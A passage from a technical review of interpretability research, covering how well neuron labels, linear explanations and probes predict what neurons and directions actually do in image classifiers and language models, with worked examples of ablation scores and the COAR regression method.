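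The size and position of the pasted object also matter. If the object is too small, the classifier still predicts the original class. Larger igloos worked quite reliably at different positions, and larger cradles less so. An analyst could not have predicted this from the formula or the weight.

A pasted object changes the activity of many units at once, and some of the failures reflect this. One of the other networks classified the corridor with the igloo as "igloo", and one classified the forest path with washing machines as "laundromat". Even when a network output the predicted class, other units may have contributed to the change. Activation patching could separate their contributions. One would paste in the igloo, hold the target unit at its value on the original corridor, and check whether the network still outputs "clean room". Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations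 as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

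## How much of a neuron's effect its label explains in ResNet-50

The scene-classifier experiments show that a unit's label can point to a class the unit supports, but not how much of the unit's effect the label explains. Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng estimated this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, mainly using a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

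### Which images a neuron affects

Most labelling methods examine only the images that activate a neuron most, which would be enough if most of the neuron's effect occurred on those images. To test this, Oikarinen and Weng zero-ablated every neuron in the network, one at a time, and recorded what changed on each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the network classifies image $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let $L(x)$ be its loss, which is larger the less probability the network gives to the correct class. The subscript $\sim k$ marks the same quantities without neuron $k$. The neuron's impact on the image is then

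$$I_k(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r(x) - r_{\sim k}(x)}{\sum_j r(x_j)} + \frac{L_{\sim k}(x) - L(x)}{\sum_j L(x_j)}\right).$$

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and its losses add up to 100. Without the neuron, it gets one of the 80 wrong, and the loss on that image rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The neuron's impact on the image is $\frac{1}{2}(1/80 + 2/100)$, or about 0.016.

"Top impact" is the share of a neuron's total impact that falls on its most activating images. With the $N$ images sorted from the most to the least activating, the top impact of the first fraction $\beta$ is

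$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}.$$

If a neuron mattered equally on all images, the top 10% would carry 10% of its impact. The absolute values mean that images on which the neuron does harm count as much as those on which it helps. The averages for ResNet-50 were as follows, where "layer 4" is the last group of convolutional layers:

| Most activating images | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, layer 4 | Share of impact, all neurons |
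|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Highly activating images have more impact than typical ones, but there are so few of them that they account for little of the total. The top 0.2% of images carry 1.5% of the impact, more than seven times their share. MILAN bases its description of a neuron on 15 images and CLIP-Dissect on 100, and those images account for about 0.3% and 1.5% of an average neuron's impact, respectively.

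These percentages measure how much of a neuron's impact a method examines, and the label it gives may still be correct for the rest. For example, if a neuron responds to birds at every level of activation, 15 images are enough to find the label "bird".

Zero-ablation also contributes to the even spread. In layer 4, as in the ResNet-18 of the previous section, each neuron adds its activation times a fixed weight to each class score. Setting the neuron to zero therefore removes both its average contribution, which is the same for every image, and the part that varies. Mean-ablation would keep the average contribution, but it wouldn't concentrate the changes on the top images. Deviations above and below an average cancel, so images with below-average activation always account for half of the total absolute change in activation.

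### Labels as weighted sums of concepts

To cover the whole range of activations, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the single label with a "linear explanation", a short list of concepts $c_i$ with weights $w_i$. The list $E$ predicts the neuron's activation on an image as

$$s(x, E) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the concept is present. Take a made-up explanation with weight 3 on "snow" and weight 1 on "dog". It predicts 3 for an empty ski slope, 1 for a dog on a lawn, 4 for a husky in snow and 0 for a kitchen. The logical formula "snow OR dog" would treat the first three images alike.

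The first step is to determine which concepts each image contains. One version of the method uses the dataset's own labels. The other uses SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that scores each image-text pair separately, so one image can match several concepts. Oikarinen and Weng calibrated SigLIP's outputs on ImageNet's labels to make them behave like probabilities. For this version, they drew about 8,400 candidate concepts from class names, the Broden labels and common English nouns.

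They then fitted the weights in two steps. The first is a regression that minimises

$$\|w^{\top} P - q\|^2 + \lambda R(w),$$

where $P$ holds the concept probabilities for all the training images, $q$ holds the neuron's activations on them, and $R$ is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This still leaves too many concepts, so the second step builds a shorter list. It repeatedly tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and keeps the one that most improves the correlation with the neuron's activation on held-out images. It stops at ten concepts, or when the next one would raise the correlation by less than 0.02. In layer 4 of ResNet-50 the SigLIP version used 4.7 concepts per neuron on average.

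Neuron 136 in layer 4 shows what the longer description can add. Its highest activations come from snow and skiing, and its lower ones from dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top images label it with snow and miss the dogs. A lower activation contributes proportionally less to each class score, but the omission could still matter a good deal for predicting the neuron's effect, because more than a hundred ImageNet classes are dog breeds and only a handful involve snow. Oikarinen and Weng didn't report how removing neuron 136 affects individual classes, so it isn't known whether the network uses the neuron's response to dogs.

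Other neurons are less divided. Neuron 140 in the same layer responds mostly to birds, and different kinds of bird activate it to different degrees. La Rosa and colleagues' formulas also cover lower activations, but they use 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways.

### Replacing a neuron with its label's prediction

A good label should let someone predict the neuron's activation on a new image without running the network. Researchers had already tested labels this way in language models, under the name "simulation". Oikarinen and Weng adapted the test to images by using a second, larger SigLIP model to predict the activation from only the label and the image. They didn't reuse the model that helps write the explanations because a misunderstanding shared by both steps would inflate the scores. A one-word label is treated as a linear explanation with a single concept of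 weight 1.

The simplest score is the correlation $\rho$ between predicted and actual activations over 10,000 test images. It treats errors of the same size alike, whether or not they affect the classification. The "ablation score" measures how the errors change the network's loss.

It starts by converting the prediction to the neuron's own scale, as $\hat a_k(x) = c\,s(x,E) + d$, with $c$ and $d$ fitted on separate images. The next step is to overwrite the neuron's activation with $\hat a_k(x)$, run the rest of the network, and add up how far the loss moves:

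$$D_{\text{label}} = \sum_x \left| L(x;\, a_k \leftarrow \hat a_k(x)) - L(x) \right|.$$

This total means little by itself, because some neurons barely affect the loss whatever value they take. Mean-ablation provides the comparison:

$$D_{\text{mean}} = \sum_x \left| L(x;\, a_k \leftarrow \bar a_k) - L(x) \right|.$$

The ablation score is the fraction of this disturbance that the label avoids:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{label}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}.$$

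A perfect prediction leaves every loss unchanged and scores 1. A useless label scores about 0, because the fit can set $c$ to zero and $d$ to the average, which turns the replacement into mean-ablation.

On layer 4 of ResNet-50, the best method reached an average of 0.073. Three invented images show how little that is:

| Image | Loss with the neuron intact | Loss with the average activation | Loss with the label's prediction |
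|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.572 |

Mean-ablation changes the three losses by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, a total of 1. The loss on the second image falls, but this still counts as a disturbance because the score measures how closely the replacement preserves the network's behaviour. Using the label's prediction instead changes the losses by 0.370, 0.185 and 0.372, a total of 0.927. The score is $1 - 0.927 = 0.073$, so using the label's prediction avoids about 7% of the disturbance from mean-ablation.

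### Why good correlations give poor ablation scores

The ablation scores are much lower than the correlations for the same labels:

| Source of the label | Average correlation | Average ablation score | $1 - \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$ at the average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Linear explanation, dataset labels | 0.292 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
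| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

Oikarinen and Weng found a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores across all the methods. A rough argument explains most of it and leads to the formula in the last column. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the neuron's activation. Replacing the activation with its average makes errors of typical size $\sigma$. Replacing it with the best linear rescaling of a prediction that has correlation $\rho$ makes errors of typical size $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If the loss moves in proportion to the error, then $D_{\text{label}}/D_{\text{mean}}$ is about $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and

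$$\alpha \approx 1 - \sqrt{1-\rho^2} \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2} \quad \text{for small } \rho.$$

The formula comes within 0.001 of the measured averages for both kinds of linear explanation. It underestimates the averages for the other methods, partly because they describe some neurons better than others. The formula's curve bends upwards, so a few well-described neurons raise the average score more than they raise the average correlation.

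On this reading, poor predictions of the activation fully explain the low ablation scores. Avoiding half of the disturbance would require a correlation of about 0.87 between the predicted and actual activations, and avoiding 90% would require more than 0.99.

Even a high ablation score would not mean that a label predicts the neuron's effect on particular classes. The label supplies only an activation, which the network's later layers turn into class scores. The ablation score weights errors in that activation by how much they change the output. A label that specified exactly when the neuron is active would therefore score 1, even if nobody could tell from it which classes the neuron supports.

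The ranking of the methods doesn't depend much on how $c$ and $d$ are set or which model is the simulator. When Oikarinen and Weng set $c$ and $d$ with a simple formula instead of optimising them for the ablation score, the best score fell from 0.073 to 0.060 and the order stayed the same. Using an ordinary CLIP model as the simulator lowered the SigLIP version's correlation from 0.377 to 0.296, more than it lowered any other method's. The SigLIP version thus owed some of its lead to the similarity between the two SigLIP models, but it still ranked first with the CLIP simulator.

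### Neurons without a simple description

Oikarinen and Weng consider whether the low scores come from poor explanations, a poor simulator, or neurons that have no simple explanation. They believe that the neurons are a large part of the problem. The differences between networks fit this view but don't prove it. The same SigLIP method reached an average correlation of 0.50 in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 and only 0.22 in ViT-L/32, a vision transformer. Some MLP neurons in the transformers they studied had correlations above 0.9, which they never saw in a convolutional network. In another transformer, ViT-L/16, every neuron in the last block was inactive on all the images, and deleting that whole block didn't change the network's accuracy.

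Another possible reason is that some neurons depend on what an image does not contain. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define an "encoded absence" in *What is Missing?* as a case where adding a concept to an image lowers a neuron's activation. This can happen when the neuron has a positive weight from a detector of one concept and a negative weight from a detector of another. The neuron is then most active when the first concept is present and the second is missing, so its most activating images show the first concept but not the second.

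They tested for such neurons by pasting small patches into a corner of the 100 images that most activated each one. The patches came from image regions that gave the neuron its lowest activation, measured before the non-linearity. In the last layer before a ResNet-50's classifier, the average activation was 0.18 on the original images. A random patch lowered it to 0.16, and a least-activating patch lowered it to 0.03. Both kinds of patch add the same artificial edges, so the larger fall must come from the content of the least-activating patch.

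Linear explanations can easily miss this kind of influence. Hesse and colleagues point out that the method uses activations after the ReLU, where strong suppression and a lack of response both appear as zero. The search for a short list of concepts also starts with those that have the highest weights, which favours concepts that raise the activation.

The "NOT" terms in Mu and Andreas's formulas don't supply the missing information either. When Hesse and colleagues pasted the concepts that such terms exclude into images, ResNet-50's neurons were no less active than when a random patch was pasted in. A formula gains a NOT term when the neuron's active regions don't overlap with a concept, which can happen even if the concept doesn't suppress the neuron. The image that was no longer classified as a swimming hole once its water was made blue may therefore be an unusually favourable example,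 although it came from a different network.

Some of these absences seem useful for telling similar classes apart. In the examples shown, a neuron that was important for recognising border collies became less active when parts of a Leonberger, another breed, were visible. Someone who knew only the neuron's positive label might expect it to detect border collies but would not expect it to also help the network rule out another breed.

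Most of this evidence concerns what activates a neuron, but one experiment measured effects on classification. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, using photographs in which every benign case and no malignant one contained a coloured patch. A standard correction penalises the network during training for treating the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. The corrected network still classified only 17% of malignant cases correctly when they contained a patch, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Adding a penalty for this raised the figure to 43%. The experiment shows that an object's absence can decide a classification, though it examined the network's class scores and didn't ablate individual hidden neurons.

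### What newer checks of labels measure

Researchers have since tightened the standards for neuron labels, mostly for how well they describe the inputs a neuron responds to. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues' 2025 framework showed that only five of 18 common measures detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. In one test, they randomly deleted half of a correct concept's labels, and in the other they added random labels until the concept was twice as common. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in each test. The five that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

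The main difficulty is that most concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on ten of 10,000 images, and a label that is too broad applies to those ten and ten others. An exact label would score 1 on both intersection over union and balanced accuracy. The broad label scores 0.5 on intersection over union but 0.9995 on balanced accuracy, because it is still right about nearly all the inactive images.

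The correlation used for linear explanations passes both tests when the images are sampled at random. It fails when half of the images are the ones that most activate the neuron, a common shortcut in work on language models. So the low correlations in ResNet-50 come from a demanding test, and other studies may report higher scores partly because their tests are easier.

Oikarinen and colleagues limit their framework to explanations of what a neuron responds to. They define output-based explanations as descriptions of how the network's output changes when the neuron is set to different values and the others stay the same. They consider these equally important and call their absence perhaps the framework's most significant limitation. They cite Gandelsman and colleagues' work on how CLIP neurons act through later attention layers as one example. They also accept that a neuron may need two descriptions,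 one for its input and one for its output.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many images it takes to trust a label. A labelling method picks the concept with the highest measured similarity to the neuron, and with thousands of candidates one may win by luck. For a set $C$ of candidates and $n$ independently sampled images, they prove that all the measured accuracies are within

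$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of their true values with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The chosen concept is then at most $2r$ worse than the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $2r$ is about 0.05.

For intersection over union, only images where the neuron is active or the concept is present count towards $n$. With 500 such images, $2r$ rises to about 0.21, which is a weak guarantee when good scores are often that low. Accuracy has the tightest guarantee of the measures compared, but it fails both the test for labels that are too broad and the test for labels that are too narrow. Even when we can be confident that a method has found the candidate with the highest accuracy, that candidate may therefore be a poor label.

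Yan and colleagues also measured how much a label depends on the particular images used. They randomly resampled the image collection 100 times, labelled neurons of a ResNet-50 on each resample, and kept each neuron's most frequent labels until these covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. The resulting set contains the correct concept with a known minimum probability under certain assumptions, mainly that this concept is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. Network Dissection gave fairly stable, concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more and included words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", which don't indicate any ImageNet class that the neuron might affect.

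"Faithful" here means that the label matches the neuron's activation. Yan and colleagues motivate their work with a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, where one neuron seems to respond to clouded lungs but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. Their guarantees would help catch the wrong label. To find out whether the diagnosis depends on the neuron, one would have to ablate it.

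The image edits in *LINE*, which remove the labelled object from a photograph, also test only the neuron's activation. Sometimes the editing model failed to remove the object or left visible flaws, which made it hard to tell a wrong label from a bad edit.

In LINE's other results, labels scored high on one input-side measure and low on another. Averaged over six networks, their AUC was 0.95, meaning that generated pictures of the labelled concept activated the neuron more than ordinary images did in about 95% of comparisons. But the average correlation between the label's match to an image and the neuron's activation was only about 0.05. The method used to calculate this correlation gives lower values than Oikarinen and Weng's, with about 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect on an ImageNet ResNet-50 instead of 0.19. Even so, a label can name something that reliably activates a neuron and still poorly predict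 its activation on most images.

### Describing what a neuron does to the output

The strongest evidence that output-based descriptions add something comes from language models. In the tests described in the opening section, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to produce such descriptions. The first multiplies the vector that a feature adds to the model's internal state by the matrix that turns internal states into word scores, then lists the words the feature promotes or suppresses most. The second sets the feature to a high value on a few texts and records which words' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then writes a one-sentence summary of the words.

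In those tests, such descriptions predicted the effects of steering (amplifying a feature while the model writes) better than descriptions based on activating texts did, but they were worse at predicting what activates the feature. The difference was often 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three descriptions gave the best results on both tests in nearly every setting, and for Gemma-2 the combinations improved on the best single description by 6% to 10%. The one exception was predicting activations in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, where a more elaborate method for describing activating texts did slightly better.

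Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared descriptions from activating texts with descriptions from promoted words for 100 features. They chose only features for which both descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together. For another 23, the promoted words expressed a broader concept than the activating texts, and for 13 there was no clear connection. Features that failed a test might well show more disagreement.

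However, steering differs from ablation. Amplifying a feature can push the model into states it never reaches by itself, so a description that predicts the effects of steering may still miss what the feature does at ordinary values. The tests also didn't distinguish words that a feature promotes from words it suppresses, although for a classifier we also want to predict the direction of an effect.

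In layer 4 of ResNet-50, the final weights already provide an output-based description. If $w_{c,k}$ is the weight from neuron $k$ to class $c$, and $a_k(x)$ is the neuron's activation averaged over positions, then mean-ablating the neuron lowers the class score by exactly

$$w_{c,k}\,\bigl(a_k(x) - \bar a_k\bigr).$$

The label is needed only to estimate $a_k(x)$ for an image that the network hasn't processed. Replacing $a_k(x)$ with $\hat a_k(x)$, the value predicted from the label, gives a predicted change for every class and image.

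The weight connecting a neuron in the last hidden layer to a class is the same for all images, so the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the class score equals the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This correlation is 0.38 for an average neuron with the best labels. In earlier layers, no fixed weight connects a neuron to a class, because the neuron's effect passes through further non-linearities and depends on which other neurons the image activates.

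## Information that a probe can read but the model does not use

Besides labelling single neurons, researchers often relate concepts to a network's whole internal state by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from that state. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the state's values for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. If the probe does well on new images, the concept is decodable from the state, but the network may not use that information.

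Suppose two neurons both have activation 1 on images with a dog and 0 on all others, and the network computes its "dog" score as

$$s = 2a_1 + 0 \cdot a_2.$$

A probe can detect dogs perfectly from either neuron. Ablating the first lowers the score from 2 to 0, while ablating the second changes nothing. This is possible because the probe's accuracy depends only on the activations, while the effect of ablating a neuron also depends on the weights that come after it.

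### A vision transformer that counts

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared decodability with causal use in a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects. The model, a ViT-B/32, has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. It has a token for each image patch and a CLS token, which gathers information from the patches and supplies the input to the final classification step. The images contain one to ten black shapes, either squares that fill one patch or rectangles that fill three, so every patch is completely black or empty. There are 100 images for each count, and three quarters of them were used for training. After fine-tuning, the model counted correctly on all the training and test images.

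At each layer, Huang and Chang took one object token, one background token and the CLS token from every image. They trained a linear probe on each kind of token to predict the count and measured its accuracy on the test images. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

One experiment used pairs of images to test whether the model uses the information a probe can read. In each pair, the clean image contains objects A and B, so the model answers 2, and the corrupted image contains only A, so it answers 1. The experiment then used activation patching, which copies a token's state from one run into the other at a single layer.

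Copying object B's state into the empty position in the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the token of object A, which is in both images, from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. These copies would have changed nothing if the token described only A, so it carried some information about the rest of the image, although a probe could not read the count from it accurately.

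| Token | Probe accuracy on the count | Effect of swapping the token |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Below 90%, rising with depth | Answer changes to the other image's count |
| Object, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | Reaches about 90% | None |

Swapping the CLS token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Images with more objects show how imprecise the middle-layer signal is. In one pair, the clean image has a rectangle and three squares, and the corrupted image has only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's state from the clean run raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8, counting from 0, and had no effect in layers 9 to 11. Copying the rectangle and one square together raised the answer to 3 in layers 6 and 7. Copying the rectangle and two squares never produced the correct answer of 4. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern across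 20 pairs, using the same trained model for all of them.

### How the mismatches can arise

Decoding the count with a probe is harder than changing the answer with a swap. The probe must distinguish ten counts with one set of weights for all images, while a swap copies the whole state, however it stores information, and only has to move the answer by one. Suppose a token recorded only whether the image contains any other object. A probe could then identify every image with a count of 1 but would do no better than chance among the other nine counts, for an overall accuracy of 20%. Copying that token could still change an answer of 1 to 2. The four-object results fit a partial signal of this kind, since the swaps moved the answer towards 4 without reaching it.

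A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Each probe had only about 750 training images for its 768 inputs, so training on more images might have revealed more information.

The architecture partly explains the final-layer mismatch. Attention spreads information about the count to all the tokens, so by the final layers a probe can read it even from background tokens. But a standard vision transformer computes its class scores from the CLS token alone. After the last attention layer, object tokens can no longer affect the CLS token, so swapping one there can't change the output, whatever it contains. The result is more informative for the layers just before that, where attention could still have passed the information to the CLS token.

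The CLS token in the middle layers needs a different explanation, because it does lead to the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into it. Each layer adds to a token's existing state, so later layers may add the target image's count, taken from the untouched object tokens, and outweigh the information from the swap. They describe this account as preliminary. Blocking attention from the object tokens to the CLS token in those layers could test it.

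A model can also use the information that a probe reads. In a vision transformer studied in *From Edges to Depth* (2026), removing the one direction of 768 that encodes distance from the camera raised the error in estimated depth by 165%, while removing any other raised it by less than 1%. But the experiment measured depth estimates, so it doesn't show that a classification depends on that direction.

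### Directions in Chameleon-7B and BAGEL

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, made a similar comparison in larger models that process both images and text. They asked whether the models use a direction associated with vision when they solve written spatial problems. The direction $v$ is the difference between the average text state and the average image state, scaled to length 1. They removed it from an internal state $h$ by computing

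$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v,$$

where $\alpha = 1$ removes it completely. They then compared accuracy on navigation problems, which ask whether a list of steps leads back to the start, with accuracy on logical expressions.

In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full state perfectly distinguished the two kinds of problem at all 32 layers, probably because they use different words. A probe given only the state's value along $v$ averaged 94% accuracy in layers 0 to 6 and 98% in layers 7 to 15. The effect of removing $v$ was concentrated in far fewer layers. At layer 5, removal lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logical expressions by 5.6. Navigation accuracy fell by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, by no more than 6 at layers 0 to 4, and not at all at layer 20. The probe was most accurate across a broad range of layers that included the important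 ones, but its accuracy did not identify them.

BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them, and each has its own direction. A probe along the understanding pathway's direction was right 73% of the time at layer 27, clearly better than probes along random directions. Yet removing this direction did not selectively hurt performance on spatial problems. Removing 16 directions from the same pathway lowered accuracy more on control tasks (32.3 points) than on spatial problems (19.7 points). By contrast, removing the generation pathway's single direction lowered accuracy by 16.8 points more on spatial problems than on control tasks.

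Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite mismatch. Removing its direction at layer 8 had a far stronger selective effect than removing random directions, but a probe along this direction identified the kind of problem only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

All of these probes predicted which kind of problem a text contained, which is easier to infer from vocabulary than from spatial reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the navigation problems alone, to predict whether the endpoint lies ahead of or behind the start. In the model Emu3, such a probe was right 90% of the time, although the model answered only 12% to 18% of the same problems correctly. But the probe worked best at the embedding layer, before the network's main computation, so it may have relied on surface cues in the text.

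### From tokens and directions to neurons

None of these experiments isolates a single neuron. Swapping a token replaces all 768 of its values, and removing a direction changes a weighted mixture of values. The experiments also intervene on the state that passes between layers, not on the hidden values inside an MLP.

The counting study still matters for neurons in vision transformers, because the same MLP neuron acts on every token. In the last MLP layer of a model that classifies from the CLS token, a neuron's activity on the patch tokens cannot affect the answer. A label based on the patches that activate the neuron could therefore be correct and still give no information about the neuron's effect on classification. However, the study doesn't show how many neurons are like this, or that networks usually don't use neurons whose concept a probe can read.

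In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) ran a test closer to single neurons, checking whether the units that are best for linear decoding are also those whose ablation hurts performance. They used four ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each class and layer, they measured how much more active each unit was on the class than on other images (its selectivity) and how active it was on average (its magnitude). They split the layer's units into four bands by selectivity, then split each band into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

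They then trained a linear probe on each group to recognise the class. Separately, they zero-ablated each group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes. The probes worked best on groups of units that were much more active on the class and on groups that were much more active on other classes. But ablating units that were more active on other classes had no effect on how well the network recognised the class. The correct class fell furthest when they ablated the group that was both most selective for the class and most active.

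In AlexNet, ablating that group in the third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. "Junco", a kind of bird, fell by no more than 60 places in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in the other two networks more of the groups mattered. Hayne and colleagues used 50 classes for AlexNet but only eight for each of the others.

The choice of zero-ablation probably explains part of the mismatch. Units that are more active on other classes tend to have low activations on images of the target class. A probe can use this low activity to identify the class, but zero-ablation hardly changes it, whereas mean-ablation would raise it and might well make the class harder to recognise. Zeroing highly active units also removes more activity, so the size of the activations should affect the damage to some extent whatever the later weights are. Still, the experiment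 shows that a probe can decode a class well from a group of units even when zero-ablating them does little damage.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. Of the 100 learned features most aligned with the probe's weights, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Ablating features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

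Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features partly by their influence on the answer, so their larger effect is not surprising. A fairer test of the probe used 16 features chosen by both the probe's weights and the features' activations. Ablating these flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for 16 features chosen by weight alone. A probe's weights can therefore help to find features that affect the answer, but they are a poor guide without the activations.

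In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) make the most direct comparison for single neurons. They ranked the neurons in multilingual BERT, meaning the 768 values of a word's internal state, by their relevance to grammatical properties such as tense and gender. Two rankings came from probes, and a third used only the difference between a neuron's average activations for, say, masculine and feminine words. The neurons ranked highest by this difference usually gave somewhat lower probe accuracy than those ranked highest by the probes. But in most cases, changing them altered the property in the model's output more often and with fewer neurons.

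### When the intervention is at fault

An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept, because the researchers may have removed the wrong thing. Suppose $y$ is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, and two neurons share some unrelated variation $n$:

$$a_1 = y + n, \qquad a_2 = n.$$

A linear probe can recover the concept $y$ exactly from the state $(y+n,\; n)$ by computing $a_1 - a_2$. It gives the second neuron as much weight as the first, although the second contains no information about the concept by itself. Removing the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, changes the state to $(y/2+n,\; y/2+n)$, which leaves half of the concept's signal in the first neuron and moves the other half into the second.

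*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports this problem in vision models, where a linear classifier's weights can predict a concept accurately but misrepresent the direction of its signal. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes it to the training objective, which favors any weight that improves the separation, even one on noise or unrelated features. Both papers fix this by predicting the activations from the concept instead of the concept from the activations. In the example, this gives the correct direction, $(1, 0)$, if $n$ is unrelated to $y$.

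Zhang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Chameleon-30B. They first estimated the vision direction from the model's embedding table and from artificial image tokens. Removing that direction had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then estimated it again from real images processed by the model's own image tokeniser, and the direction changed considerably. Removing the new direction in the middle layers lowered the navigation score by 33.2 points more than the control task score. If they had stopped at the first result, they would have wrongly concluded that the larger model did not use such a direction.

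In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed two checks on an intervention, both using separately trained probes. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target concept, and selectivity measures how little it changed other concepts. They tested interventions on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, in BERT's final layer. One method, INLP, removes the directions that a series of classifiers use, and another, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers to push the state to the opposite value.

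The removal method scored 0.33 on completeness, while the method that pushes the state to the opposite value scored 1.00. Their selectivity was similar, at 0.78 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. More complete interventions tended to affect BERT's choice of verb more, so a weak effect may reflect an incomplete intervention.

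Antverg and Belinkov found the same with neurons. Setting 50 neurons chosen for Spanish gender to zero caused errors in 1% of predictions. When they shifted the same neurons towards their average values for the other gender, 49% of predictions were wrong, and in 37% the model produced the right word with the wrong gender. The later layers clearly respond to these neurons, but they may depend on them less at ordinary values, because the shifts were as large as eight times the average difference between the genders.

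The effect of removing information also depends on where it is removed. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports that nesting depth and distance could be read from the internal state of small transformers that complete bracket sequences. Removing a few of the corresponding directions from that state barely affected accuracy, while blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered it by about 97 points. But removing probe directions from the vectors that determine attention did disrupt attention to that bracket, so the network probably does use this information.

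In the counting study, Huang and Chang replaced a token's whole state, so they could not have chosen the wrong direction within it. But in the final layers many other tokens also contain the count, and later attention could read it from any of them. Replacing one token's state therefore can't show whether the tokens matter as a group. Redundancy creates the same problem for single neurons. In most of their tests on layer 2 of multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could zero-ablate about 400 of the 768 neurons without changing the error rate. Finding no effect from ablating one neuron would therefore be weak evidence that the model does not use that neuron.

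## Predicting the effect of ablations by regression

When several neurons carry the same information, ablating them one at a time can fail to detect any of them. Shah and colleagues instead ablate large random sets of components together and use regression to estimate each component's contribution. Their method, COAR ("component attribution via regression"), needs no concept labels. For a single image, it predicts the classifier's margin after any given set of components is removed.

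### How COAR works

A component here is any part of the network that has its own weights and can be switched off separately, such as a convolutional filter. Shah and colleagues call the general task component modelling. For one image $x$, the aim is to find a simple function that predicts $m(x; S)$, the margin that the network would have after the ablation of a set $S$ of components. COAR uses a plain sum, with one score for every component still in place:

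$$\hat m(x; S) = b(x) + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i(x).$$

To fit the scores, COAR picks a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the components, say 5%. It sets the weights of those components to zero, runs the network on the image and records the margin of the correct class. It repeats this tens of thousands of times with new subsets. A linear regression then finds the values of $b$ and $w_i$ that minimise the squared difference between predicted and recorded margins. The test measures the correlation between predicted and actual margins on subsets not used in the fit.

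Take an invented network with three components, A, B and C, whose margin on some image is

$$m = \min(3,\; 2k_A + 2k_B + k_C) - 0.5,$$

where each $k$ is 1 if the component is in place and 0 if it is ablated. The intact margin is 2.5. An analyst who doesn't know this formula runs four ablations and gets four equations:

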